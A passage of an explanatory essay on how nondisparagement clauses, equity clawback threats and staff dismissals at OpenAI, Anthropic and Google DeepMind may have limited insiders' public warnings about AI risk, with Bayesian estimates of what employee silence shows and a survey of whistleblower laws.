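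The same agreement also let OpenAI buy out a former employee's units at any time for what it called fair market value. OpenAI could also remove someone as a holder if it judged, in good faith, that their continued membership would seriously harm its interests, and then cancel their units. Although neither provision refers to criticism, a former employee who was thinking of speaking out would still have had reason to worry about both.

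### Kokotajlo's refusal and Altman's apology

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022, resigned in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it tried to build AI generally smarter than humans. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) reproduces his later statement that the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI made it clear he would lose his vested equity if he refused to sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more than the equity.

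TIME reported that about $2 million was at stake, and Kokotajlo estimated that this equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. By refusing to sign, he remained free to say publicly that he thought the company was behaving badly, and to confirm that OpenAI had asked him to promise not to criticize it. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

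OpenAI responded to Piper's first article by saying that it had never cancelled any current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. A spokesperson replied only that the statement "reflects reality". The next day Altman apologised. He acknowledged that the exit documents had a provision about cancelling equity, repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

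The documents in the second Vox article made that harder to accept. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement, dated 10 April 2023, in three places. Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, had signed a separation letter that gave the employee 60 days to sign a release "in order to retain such Units". The release was in the name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. In a leaked message to staff, Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, wrote that the provision had existed since 2019, that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

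Kwon's signature is more damaging than Altman's. Altman could have signed the agreement without reading as far as the cancellation clause, which is on page 51 of a dense legal document. Kwon signed a short letter, where one plain sentence is much harder to overlook. The documents establish that OpenAI's senior leaders had approved the terms, but not that Altman personally understood them. OpenAI did not directly answer Piper's question about how the clauses had got into an agreement Altman had signed.

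After the second article, OpenAI went further and promised to remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from the promises they had already made, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It then wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also told them it would not enforce the nondisparagement terms.

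The exception covers mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to disparage the employee. It matters because people with enough bargaining power to obtain that promise are likely to be senior, and may know more than most about how the company makes decisions. OpenAI did not say how many such agreements existed or who had signed them.

Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI's saying it did not intend to enforce an agreement was very different from revoking it. He is right that a signed release would have been safer, but OpenAI would have had great difficulty suing former staff for criticism after telling them in writing that they were free to criticise, and the publicity would have been terrible. Former staff had better reason to worry about whether they could sell their equity in tender offers. At first OpenAI said only that they had historically been able to sell at the same price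 "regardless of where they work", which did not cover people who had refused to sign or had criticised the company. In June 2024 CNBC reported that OpenAI would let current and former staff sell on equal terms.

### Why the threat could work without being carried out

OpenAI's statement that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity may well be true, and no public case contradicts it, but it is weak evidence that staff were free to speak. The more departing employees the threat persuaded to sign, the fewer occasions OpenAI would have had to carry it out.

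If an employee with $2 million in vested units thinks there is only a 10% chance that OpenAI would cancel them and get away with it, refusing to sign has an expected cost of $200,000, plus any lawyer's fees. Signing costs no money, and to someone with no plans to criticise the company, the promise seems to give up nothing of value. Most people would also pay more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of losing nearly everything they own, and for many at OpenAI the units were worth more than their salaries.

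Even after signing, anyone who wanted to publish a critical article had to consider whether OpenAI would call it a breach and try to recover their units. The agreement barred them from discussing its terms, so they could not easily ask former colleagues how they had handled the same problem and had to guess how serious the company was about enforcement.

Kokotajlo confirmed in May 2024 that he had kept his equity. But he had resigned in April, so his 60 days would have lasted until at least 31 May, and Altman made his public promise on 18 May, before that deadline. His case therefore does not show whether OpenAI would have cancelled his units after the deadline if Piper had not published.

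OpenAI later said it had not taken equity "even when people didn't sign", which implies that others had refused and lost nothing. If so, the company could have told departing staff that their equity was safe whether or not they signed, but its representatives were telling them the opposite that spring.

### Were the terms enforceable?

No court appears to have ruled on the agreements. The employees' best legal argument was that a contract requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering them units they had already earned, like an employer offering last month's salary in exchange for a new promise.

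OpenAI could have replied that the units had always come with the 60-day condition, so employees never owned them outright until they had signed a release. That reply is reasonable for an ordinary release of claims but weaker for a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, because the condition in the Aestas agreement mentioned only claims, and courts are wary of letting one side fill in important new terms years later. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Her comment was about normal practice, though, and an unusual term can still be valid.

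The nondisparagement clause also had limits that a court might have recognized. It exempted rights that employees cannot legally sign away, including the right under federal labour law to act together over working conditions. Its wording about harming OpenAI's reputation might not have covered sober technical criticism. But a former employee who relied on that reading would have risked losing their vested equity.

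Under OpenAI's release, disputes went to private arbitration in San Francisco, so an employee who fought the company would not normally have got a public trial. Each side would pay half the cost of the proceedings, and the loser would generally pay the winner's legal fees. Even if the employee won, the next person facing the same choice might not have found out, and the win would not necessarily have let the employee take part in a tender offer.

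Some people who signed the exit agreement had no grievance against OpenAI. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who left in 2023, wrote after being released from the agreement that he had left on very good terms, had not been planning to criticise the company, and had signed only to avoid losing his vested equity. He did not see why anyone would have signed if they had believed their equity was safe anyway. Because Hilton had no obvious quarrel with OpenAI, his account makes it hard to believe that leavers misunderstood what the company was asking of them.

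Leopold Aschenbrenner's case was different because his equity had not yet vested. OpenAI fired him in 2024, shortly before he would have earned equity worth close to $1 million. According to Mowshowitz's summary of his account, OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed the exit documents, and he refused. The contract would have been legally stronger because OpenAI was offering something he did not already own. The distinction matters little to the public, since either kind of payment can buy a critic's silence. Aschenbrenner says he was fired because he had sent the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI later told the New York Times that his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

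### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI began releasing its former staff, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Hilton signed by name. All four current OpenAI employees and two former ones signed anonymously. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

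The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak duties to share it. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not help enough, in their view, because these focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity;
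2. to give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. to support open criticism, as long as people protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the letter's first point. The fourth was the most contentious, because it covered NDAs as well as promises not to criticise. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that disclosing confidential information from AI companies could be "outright dangerous", even with good intentions. He thought the letter would let safety staff make disclosures based on their own judgement. He added that companies had long tolerated public warnings about AI from their staff, and that this depended on trusting them not to reveal secrets.

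The signatories had anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that people should use an anonymous internal process first and avoid revealing more than necessary, but wrote that staff should remain free to go to the public until such a process existed. At a company without one, the fourth principle would have taken effect immediately, so Achiam's criticism has some merit. A company could have removed most of the difficulty by setting up the process. His argument also doesn't support nondisparagement clauses, since a person can criticise a company without revealing secrets.

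The letter did not describe a particular accident or concealed test. Neel Nanda, a signatory from Google DeepMind who had previously worked at Anthropic, said there was nothing he currently wanted to warn about at either company. Platformer covered the letter under the headline *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The signatories may have had no alarming secrets, or they may have had some that their NDAs still covered. The letter is good evidence that some insiders feared retaliation, but it provides little evidence about how dangerous OpenAI's models were.

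### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the agreements. They wrote to the SEC's chair on 1 July, and the letter became public later that month. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) reports two of the main allegations: that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that it barred them from receiving government whistleblower rewards.

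The release published by Vox supports these allegations only in part. It barred employees from disclosing any proprietary information without the chief operating officer's written consent. But under another paragraph, nothing in the release prevented employees from giving information to a state or federal agency. The whistleblowers may have been referring to other OpenAI contracts, such as those staff signed when they joined. The release also made employees give up money from claims that an agency pursued on their behalf. It is less clear whether this covered a reward paid by the SEC itself, because one version of the waiver mentioned only money from OpenAI.

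The allegation about rewards was plausible. In 2023 the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, another private company, $225,000 for separation agreements that made staff waive whistleblower awards, even though the agreements let them take part in investigations. OpenAI said in response to the complaint that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the nondisparagement terms.

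The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* quotes the whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, as saying that the SEC had responded, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman with concerns that the agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024). The SEC appears to have announced no charges against OpenAI over the matter, and the complaint remains an allegation. Since the SEC normally investigates in private, the absence of charges could mean that it found no violation, lost interest or never began an investigation.

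### What Anthropic acknowledged

OpenAI's competitors soon faced similar questions. At the end of June 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also asked employees to sign nondisparagement agreements that they could not disclose. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in July.

McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had routinely put nondisparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He acknowledged that this conflicted with the company's mission and said that Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed was free to disclose it, and he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. He also said that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

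This practice was milder than OpenAI's, because severance pay is usually extra money and a person who turns it down keeps everything they have earned. But before July 2024, someone could still have mistaken a former Anthropic employee's silence for approval, as with OpenAI. Anthropic responded only after an outsider raised the matter in public. It promised not to enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns, but a complaint about how the company treated its customers, for example, might not have qualified.

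Money can affect what people say even when no contract mentions criticism. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and warned publicly that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Staff had to stay six months for their equity to vest, so Coxon gave his up, whereas Kokotajlo had risked equity that had already vested. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, but he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Former employees can hold such equity for years. Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) describes a former OpenAI researcher who holds $700,000 of equity in the company and thinks it is overvalued.

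### What testimony the public lost

The provision existed from 2019 until May 2024, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the board's dismissal of Altman. The directors complained of his lack of candour but gave few details. Former employees who had signed the release could have put their equity at risk by describing how candid he had been with them. Most current employees demanded his return, but the outcome also affected the value of their equity, which Platformer notes could have been worth millions to them. The public therefore heard a good deal from people who stood to gain from Altman's return and little from people who had left. Those who had left might have supported him as well, but few of them could have criticised him without risking their equity.

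The best indication of what was missing is what people said once they felt free to speak. In June 2024 Kokotajlo told the New York Times about Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, which Rosie Campbell later described at the 2026 trial. Microsoft denied the report and then confirmed it. The public learned of the test about a year and a half after it took place in late 2022. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told the journalist Sharon Goldman that nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

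Both disclosures concerned the company's conduct more than the dangers of a particular model. The first could have helped a reader in 2023 judge whether OpenAI followed its own safety procedures. The second would have helped anyone assessing a reassurance based on the size or expertise of the safety team. Neither required revealing a technical secret, although OpenAI might have considered the India test confidential.

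On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit to accept a brief opposing the company's plan to restructure. They had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, and four of them, including Hilton and Kokotajlo, had also signed the Right to Warn letter. They argued that the company would betray its mission if its nonprofit gave up control of the business, and said that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit and reassure them. Outsiders could hardly have obtained this account of promises made inside the company in any other way.

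One of the twelve, Todor Markov, went further in a declaration to the court, accusing Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. His accusation directly contradicts Altman's apology, but it does not prove what Altman had read or understood when he signed the Aestas agreement. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor.

The filing does not measure how much speech the agreements had suppressed. Hilton had signed one and could not safely have joined such a brief in 2023, but Kokotajlo never signed. Campbell and Steven Adler, who also joined the brief, left OpenAI late in 2024, when the standard papers no longer contained the clause. Some of the twelve might have spoken earlier if they could, while others had no reason to speak until the restructuring.

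Former staff did not reveal a string of hidden disasters after OpenAI released them from their non-disparagement terms. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the agreements concealed something catastrophic. The NDAs remained in force, anyone with unsold units still had an interest in the company's success, and people bound by mutual agreements were not released. Some who had wanted to warn the public in 2021 or 2022 may also have found by 2024 that the models they worried about were obsolete. OpenAI has not published the number of people who signed, and even a list of signatories would not show which of them had wanted to speak.

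## Weighing what employees say and do not say

A reader who does not know which former employees signed an agreement can still estimate how much such agreements weaken the evidence from their silence. Suppose that 20 people who knew a company's safety work well have left it, and none of them has publicly warned of a serious problem. Suppose also that if there were one, each of them would have spoken about it with a probability of 10%. The chance that all 20 would have stayed silent is

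0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

If the reader's suspicion of a serious problem was 30% beforehand, Bayes' rule lowers it to

0.30 × 0.12 / (0.30 × 0.12 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.05.

Most of these people would have kept quiet whatever they knew, so one person's silence would lower the suspicion only from 30% to 28%. It would take 20 silent people to lower it to 5%.

If contracts cut each person's probability of speaking to 1%, the chance that all 20 stay silent about a serious problem is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and their silence lowers the outsider's suspicion only to about 26%. The outsider sees the same 20 silent people in both cases, so counting them is of little use without some idea of what they signed.

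The calculation assumes that all 20 would have known about the problem, that each decides independently, and that nobody raises a false alarm. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance that all 20 stay silent if there is a serious problem | Chance that they stay silent if there is none | Suspicion after the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 12% | 100% | 5% |
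| Contracts cut the probability of speaking to 1% | 82% | 100% | 26% |
| Only five of the 20 would have known | 59% | 100% | 20% |
| The 20 share the same fears | 51% | 100% | 18% |
| Each has a 3% chance of raising a false alarm | 12% | 54% | 9% |

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. Former colleagues talk to one another, consult the same lawyers and read the same news when a company sues someone. In the fourth row, there is a 50% chance that something has frightened all of them into silence, and otherwise each has a 20% chance of speaking. Each person's overall chance of speaking is still 10%, but the silence is much weaker evidence because one frightening event could explain all of it.

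A single warning would prove that the problem was real only if false alarms were impossible, but people misjudge risks and some leave with a grudge. With the 3% false-alarm rate in the last row, at least one person would speak in 88% of the cases with a serious problem and 46% of the cases without one. Learning that somebody has spoken therefore raises the probability of a serious problem from 30% to about 45%. To learn more, a reader has to look at what the person says and how they know it.

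### Statements that a person is free to speak

Some former employees of AI companies make this easier by stating publicly that no agreement stops them from criticising their old employer. Suppose that 12 of the 20 have done so, and that the reader cautiously assumes that contracts restrict the other eight. The chance that all 20 stay silent is then 0.9¹² × 0.99⁸, or about 26%, and the suspicion falls to about 10%.

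The practice resembles the *warrant canary*, a notice in which an internet company regularly states that it has received no secret government order. If the company receives an order it may not reveal, it stops publishing the notice. Similarly, someone whose contract forbids them to mention it can usually still refrain from claiming to be free to speak.

Readers can infer much from a former employee's silence about restrictive agreements only if most people who are free of them say so. Suppose that half of a company's former staff have signed such an agreement, and that none of them would falsely deny it. If 60% of the others announce that they are free, a person who has announced nothing has about a 71% chance of having signed. If only 10% announce it, the chance is about 53%, barely above the initial 50%. Many people who are free will say nothing because they have never heard of the practice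 of announcing it or see no reason to discuss their contracts in public.

A truthful statement can also leave out a lot. Someone who never promised not to criticise the company may still have an NDA, unsold equity or a job with one of its customers. The most useful statement would cover these too: "I have not promised anyone that I won't criticise the company, and I own no shares in it. I may not reveal its unpublished research." It should have a date, because a person can sign a new agreement years later, for example to settle a dispute.

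Companies could give better information than individuals can. A company could announce, for example, that 140 people left last year and that six of them signed a nondisparagement agreement. This would reveal no technical secret and would not identify anybody. Readers would also not have to guess how common these agreements are from the few people who discuss their contracts.

### Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

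By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly renounced most of their nondisparagement terms. Google had gone less far with Google DeepMind's staff in Britain. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many of them had accepted a nondisparagement clause as a condition of employment. The clause had no end date, so it continued to apply after they left.

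OpenAI presented its terms to departing employees, whose vested equity was at stake. Google's British staff agreed to theirs when they joined, before they could know what they might want to criticise. Press accounts of Google's terms do not mention any threat to equity. The main risk for anyone who broke them was a lawsuit from one of the richest companies in the world.

The clause became a public issue after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, left in October over Google's military work. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that Liguori had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but found that "being sued by Google is different". She spoke publicly anyway, and her example led colleagues to check their own contracts. Dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause. The Washington Post, which had seen one of the contracts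 and interviewed two employees, reported the dispute on 3 November.

According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), which summarises the Post's report, a Google executive responded by telling staff that the company does not apply the restriction to former employees. A spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the part that extended the ban beyond employment from the contracts it gives new hires. Existing contracts did not change, as the subheading of IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) also notes. Staff wanted Google to remove the clause from those too. The number of people who have signed it is undisclosed.

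The executive's assurance offers some protection. Google would find it embarrassing to sue a critic after telling its staff that it would not, and a British court might well refuse to help. But Google could withdraw the assurance for people who had not yet relied on it, and someone who left years ago may never have heard of it. Suppose the assurance raises the chance that an informed person would speak from 1% to 5%. The silence of 20 people would then lower the reader's suspicion from 30% to about 13%, which is a real reduction but still well above the 5% in the original example.

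If Google does not intend to enforce the clause, it would lose little by releasing people from it in writing. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* repeats an unnamed employee's harsher conclusion from the Post: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Lawyers often copy old clauses into new contracts without much thought, so Google may not have meant to intimidate anyone, although the clause can still have that effect. A company spokesperson said that Google had always encouraged open dialogue about safety, and pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns. Those channels may help Google find its mistakes, but they do not inform the public.

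The A.V. Club's headline calls the clause an NDA, although the article describes a nondisparagement agreement. People who leave Google can now expect to criticise it without being sued, but the reported assurance does not release anyone from a duty to protect confidential information. The change to new contracts also concerns what happens after people leave, so it does not show that new hires may criticise Google while they work there.

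Staff may eventually achieve more by acting together. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote on 1 December that a vote was approaching on whether a union should represent the 1,200 employees in London. Organisers want the right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds. The two organisers who spoke to Steinhorn asked not to be named, which suggests that some staff there still see a risk in speaking openly.

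### What these critics were in a position to know

Liguori worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. She objected mainly to Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with Israel, and to a deal that gave the Pentagon access to Google's AI. She told Breese she had known nothing about Nimbus when she joined in 2023, and much of what she says about it comes from press reports that anyone can read. Her testimony is stronger on how Google treated dissent. She says a senior manager refused to let her discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, and that Google deleted links she had posted to articles containing the word "genocide" because its policies prohibited "aggressive language".

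*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts the engineer's concern about current military contracts with speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. She did not leave because of a hidden safety test, and her resignation is not evidence that Google's models might escape human control.

In *why i left google deepmind*, another former researcher describes sending a proposal about the Pentagon deal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, who passed it to senior policy staff. The essay says that the proposal then went nowhere and that senior managers insisted Google would not sign. Anyone can verify that Google did sign, but only an insider could report that managers had ruled it out. The managers may have been sincere and lost an argument higher up, but staff who relied on their reassurance would still have been wrong.

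Before giving weight to a former employee's account, a reader can ask whether the person saw the events, whether someone else could confirm part of the account, and whether the person gains or loses by giving it. Giving up salary or equity is evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence of accuracy, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. The same questions apply to praise. A current employee who calls the company's safety work excellent risks much less than one who calls it poor.

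### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a program manager.

OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and broken "the trust essential to our work". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that, after they published a letter about their dismissals, the company said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. OpenAI told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers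 in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers' letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, went to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. The authors say they acted within the company's working norms and do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their letter and public statements give these accounts of each case:

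| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI told him orally and did not put in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Balesni | He was speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He was working on an agreement between companies, in discussion with executives and board members, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
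| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI has not publicly confirmed or denied giving these reasons, and it has not identified the policies, the information, the recipients or any resulting harm. When it spoke to Fortune, it did not link the dismissals to the researchers' contact with METR. The first news report did make such a link, based on unnamed sources. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that these sources told the Wall Street Journal the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

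Both accounts could be largely true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break company rules by sending it an internal document. Much depends on whether the rules were clear at the time. OpenAI says they were, while the researchers say that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was writing its policies as it went along. The written policy on the relevant dates, the messages and any record of approval would help considerably to settle the question, but none of these is public.

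OpenAI may have good reasons to say little. Employers usually avoid discussing the conduct of named people, and a public accusation could lead to a lawsuit. If the information was sensitive, describing it in detail would repeat the harm of disclosing it. But the researchers have already discussed their own cases, so their privacy is now a weaker reason for silence. OpenAI could at least publish the rule it says they broke.

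Critics of OpenAI point to the timing of the dismissals. On 12 September Sam Altman had called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea", and OpenAI's president later signed the White House accord that committed companies to outside evaluation. OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days after the signing, as Koch points out in the article that faulted the company's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. The timing is awkward for OpenAI but is weak evidence of its reasons, because the internal investigation may have begun well before the accord. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. So far it has not, and the agreements it reached on 16 November included one with METR.

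The three also deny two rumours. They say they were not the source of a 1 September article in The Information about concerns that OpenAI's new Astra model was harder to monitor, and that OpenAI never raised with them an allegation about a memo for its board. An outsider cannot check either denial. The three wrote the letter together, so its shared parts should not count as three separate confirmations, but each has first-hand knowledge of their own dismissal.

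### How the dismissals affect everyone else's silence

According to Wang, the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next, without being told why. OpenAI rejects that interpretation, but the effect on colleagues may be the same whichever side is right. Colleagues who know exactly what a dismissed employee did can avoid doing the same and keep raising concerns, but if the company says only that somebody mishandled information, cautious people will avoid anything that might count as mishandling.

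The letter mentions that 394 OpenAI employees had already signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatures show that many employees would take a public position, but they are little help in estimating how many would disclose a particular failure alone, which is much riskier than signing alongside hundreds of colleagues.

After their dismissal, the three warned in a letter that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saying much the same about the models' written reasoning, so readers do not have to choose between the company and its former staff on this point. They do not claim that OpenAI concealed an accident, and they call the Hugging Face investigation one of their proudest achievements. This restraint makes them seem less resentful, though they may also have left out things they are not free to disclose.

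*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. A written promise from OpenAI could help if it named the kinds of disclosure the company would not punish. A general promise of openness would leave staff as unsure of the limits as before.

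### Why employers ask for trust

In its statement of 9 October, quoted by ABC News, OpenAI argued that its work depends on "a high degree of trust". The argument is persuasive, particularly for security work. People who investigate an attack may see stolen passwords, unrepaired flaws and the victims' private data. If one of them shares this information too early, even with a well-meaning outsider, attackers may get it before the victims can protect themselves.

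A company that cannot trust its safety staff will also share less information with them. It might limit each person to a small part of an investigation or keep the most worrying results among a few executives. Those staff would then be less likely to notice a danger, and the public could learn less from their reassurance or silence. Outside evaluators also benefit from discipline inside the company, because a company that loses track of what an evaluator has received may restrict the evaluator's access next time.

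The dismissed researchers' own letter supports part of this case, because by their account a leak about a safety concern made the concern harder to address. Korbak and colleagues say that the article about Astra undermined their efforts to get several companies to limit the development of models that people cannot monitor. Competitors are unlikely to discuss such limits frankly if they expect to read about the discussions in the press.

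None of this requires a ban on criticism such as the one in Google's lifelong clause, since staff can say that a company is slow to fix flaws without revealing the flaws. The case for trust also supports clear procedures, because people can reliably follow only rules they know. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would also help the company, which could cite them the next time it accused someone of a breach.

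### What whistleblower law protects

The United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies, and existing protections mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, as the signatories of the Right to Warn letter complained. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates the gap with the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who warned a government agency beforehand that OpenAI's test might go wrong, because the test was not obviously illegal and the attack had not yet happened.

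The federal Whistleblower Protection Act does cover reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but it applies only to government employees. Most state laws require a report of a legal violation, although New York's is broader. The main protections that exist or are under discussion differ in whom they cover and what a person may report:

| Law or proposal | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom |
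|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority to act |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | AI company employees | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of the law | Recipients inside and outside the company |
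| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers, including after they leave | Among other things, likely danger to someone's health or safety, crimes and breaches of legal duties | The employer or a regulator, and the press only under stricter conditions |
| EU whistleblower rules | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |

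SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop a covered employee from making such a report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final definition of a covered employee excludes contractors, as well as engineers who build models but have no responsibility for safety risks. Such an engineer could easily be the first to notice that a training run had gone wrong.

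Sayidali and colleagues also criticise SB 53's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. A researcher's concern that a model would harm a dozen people would not meet it. The law's second ground for reporting, a violation of SB 53 itself, is more useful than their criticism suggests. A covered employee can report a company's materially false statement about catastrophic risk without showing that a catastrophe is likely. California's general whistleblower law may also help other employees who report such a statement, since the statement would break a state law.

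If OpenAI objected to Korbak and Balesni's conversations with outside safety groups, as they say it did, SB 53 would probably have given them little help. METR is neither a government authority nor part of the company, and the law does not list evaluators among the permitted recipients of disclosures. This gap is odd because companies and governments now encourage staff to cooperate with evaluators.

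In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect reports of serious dangers even when no law has been broken. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest of the proposals. They point out that courts have not interpreted a "substantial and specific" danger as requiring a catastrophe. Whistleblowers would need only a reasonable belief, and companies could not use agreements signed beforehand to force disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act includes its own version. By late August 2026 none of the three had become law.

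Even under a good law, employees have difficulty proving retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and a colleague deciding whether to speak up may not know either. SB 53 helps covered employees somewhat, because once they show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

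British law already protects warnings about some dangers that are not illegal, and it voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. Google's clause therefore could not lawfully stop a DeepMind researcher from giving a regulator a qualifying warning. But the danger must be "likely", which British tribunals have tended to read as more probable than not. A researcher who believed that a model had a 10% chance of causing a disaster might fail that test, although most people would want to hear the warning. The Employment Rights Act 2025 adds restrictions on NDAs, but these target agreements that silence workers about harassment or discrimination and would not help with a warning about a model.

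In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. The EU's general protections against retaliation were due to cover such reports from August 2026. Because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, ignoring a serious danger can itself be a breach. This narrows the gap American whistleblowers face, at least for people who can connect their concern to one of the Act's duties.

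Most of these protections are for confidential reports to officials or managers, so better laws may not lead to more public warnings. An employee who can safely tell a regulator has less reason to risk telling a newspaper, and the public may assume that employees who reported privately said nothing. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the attorney general, from January 2027, to publish an annual report with anonymous, aggregated information about disclosures by covered employees.

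## Asking the same questions of AI risk organisations

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect people who work for developers of frontier AI, but not researchers at the AI risk organisations that warn about those developers. Some of these organisations also keep work secret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a useful case because it published a long defence of its secrecy and later reported how the research had turned out.

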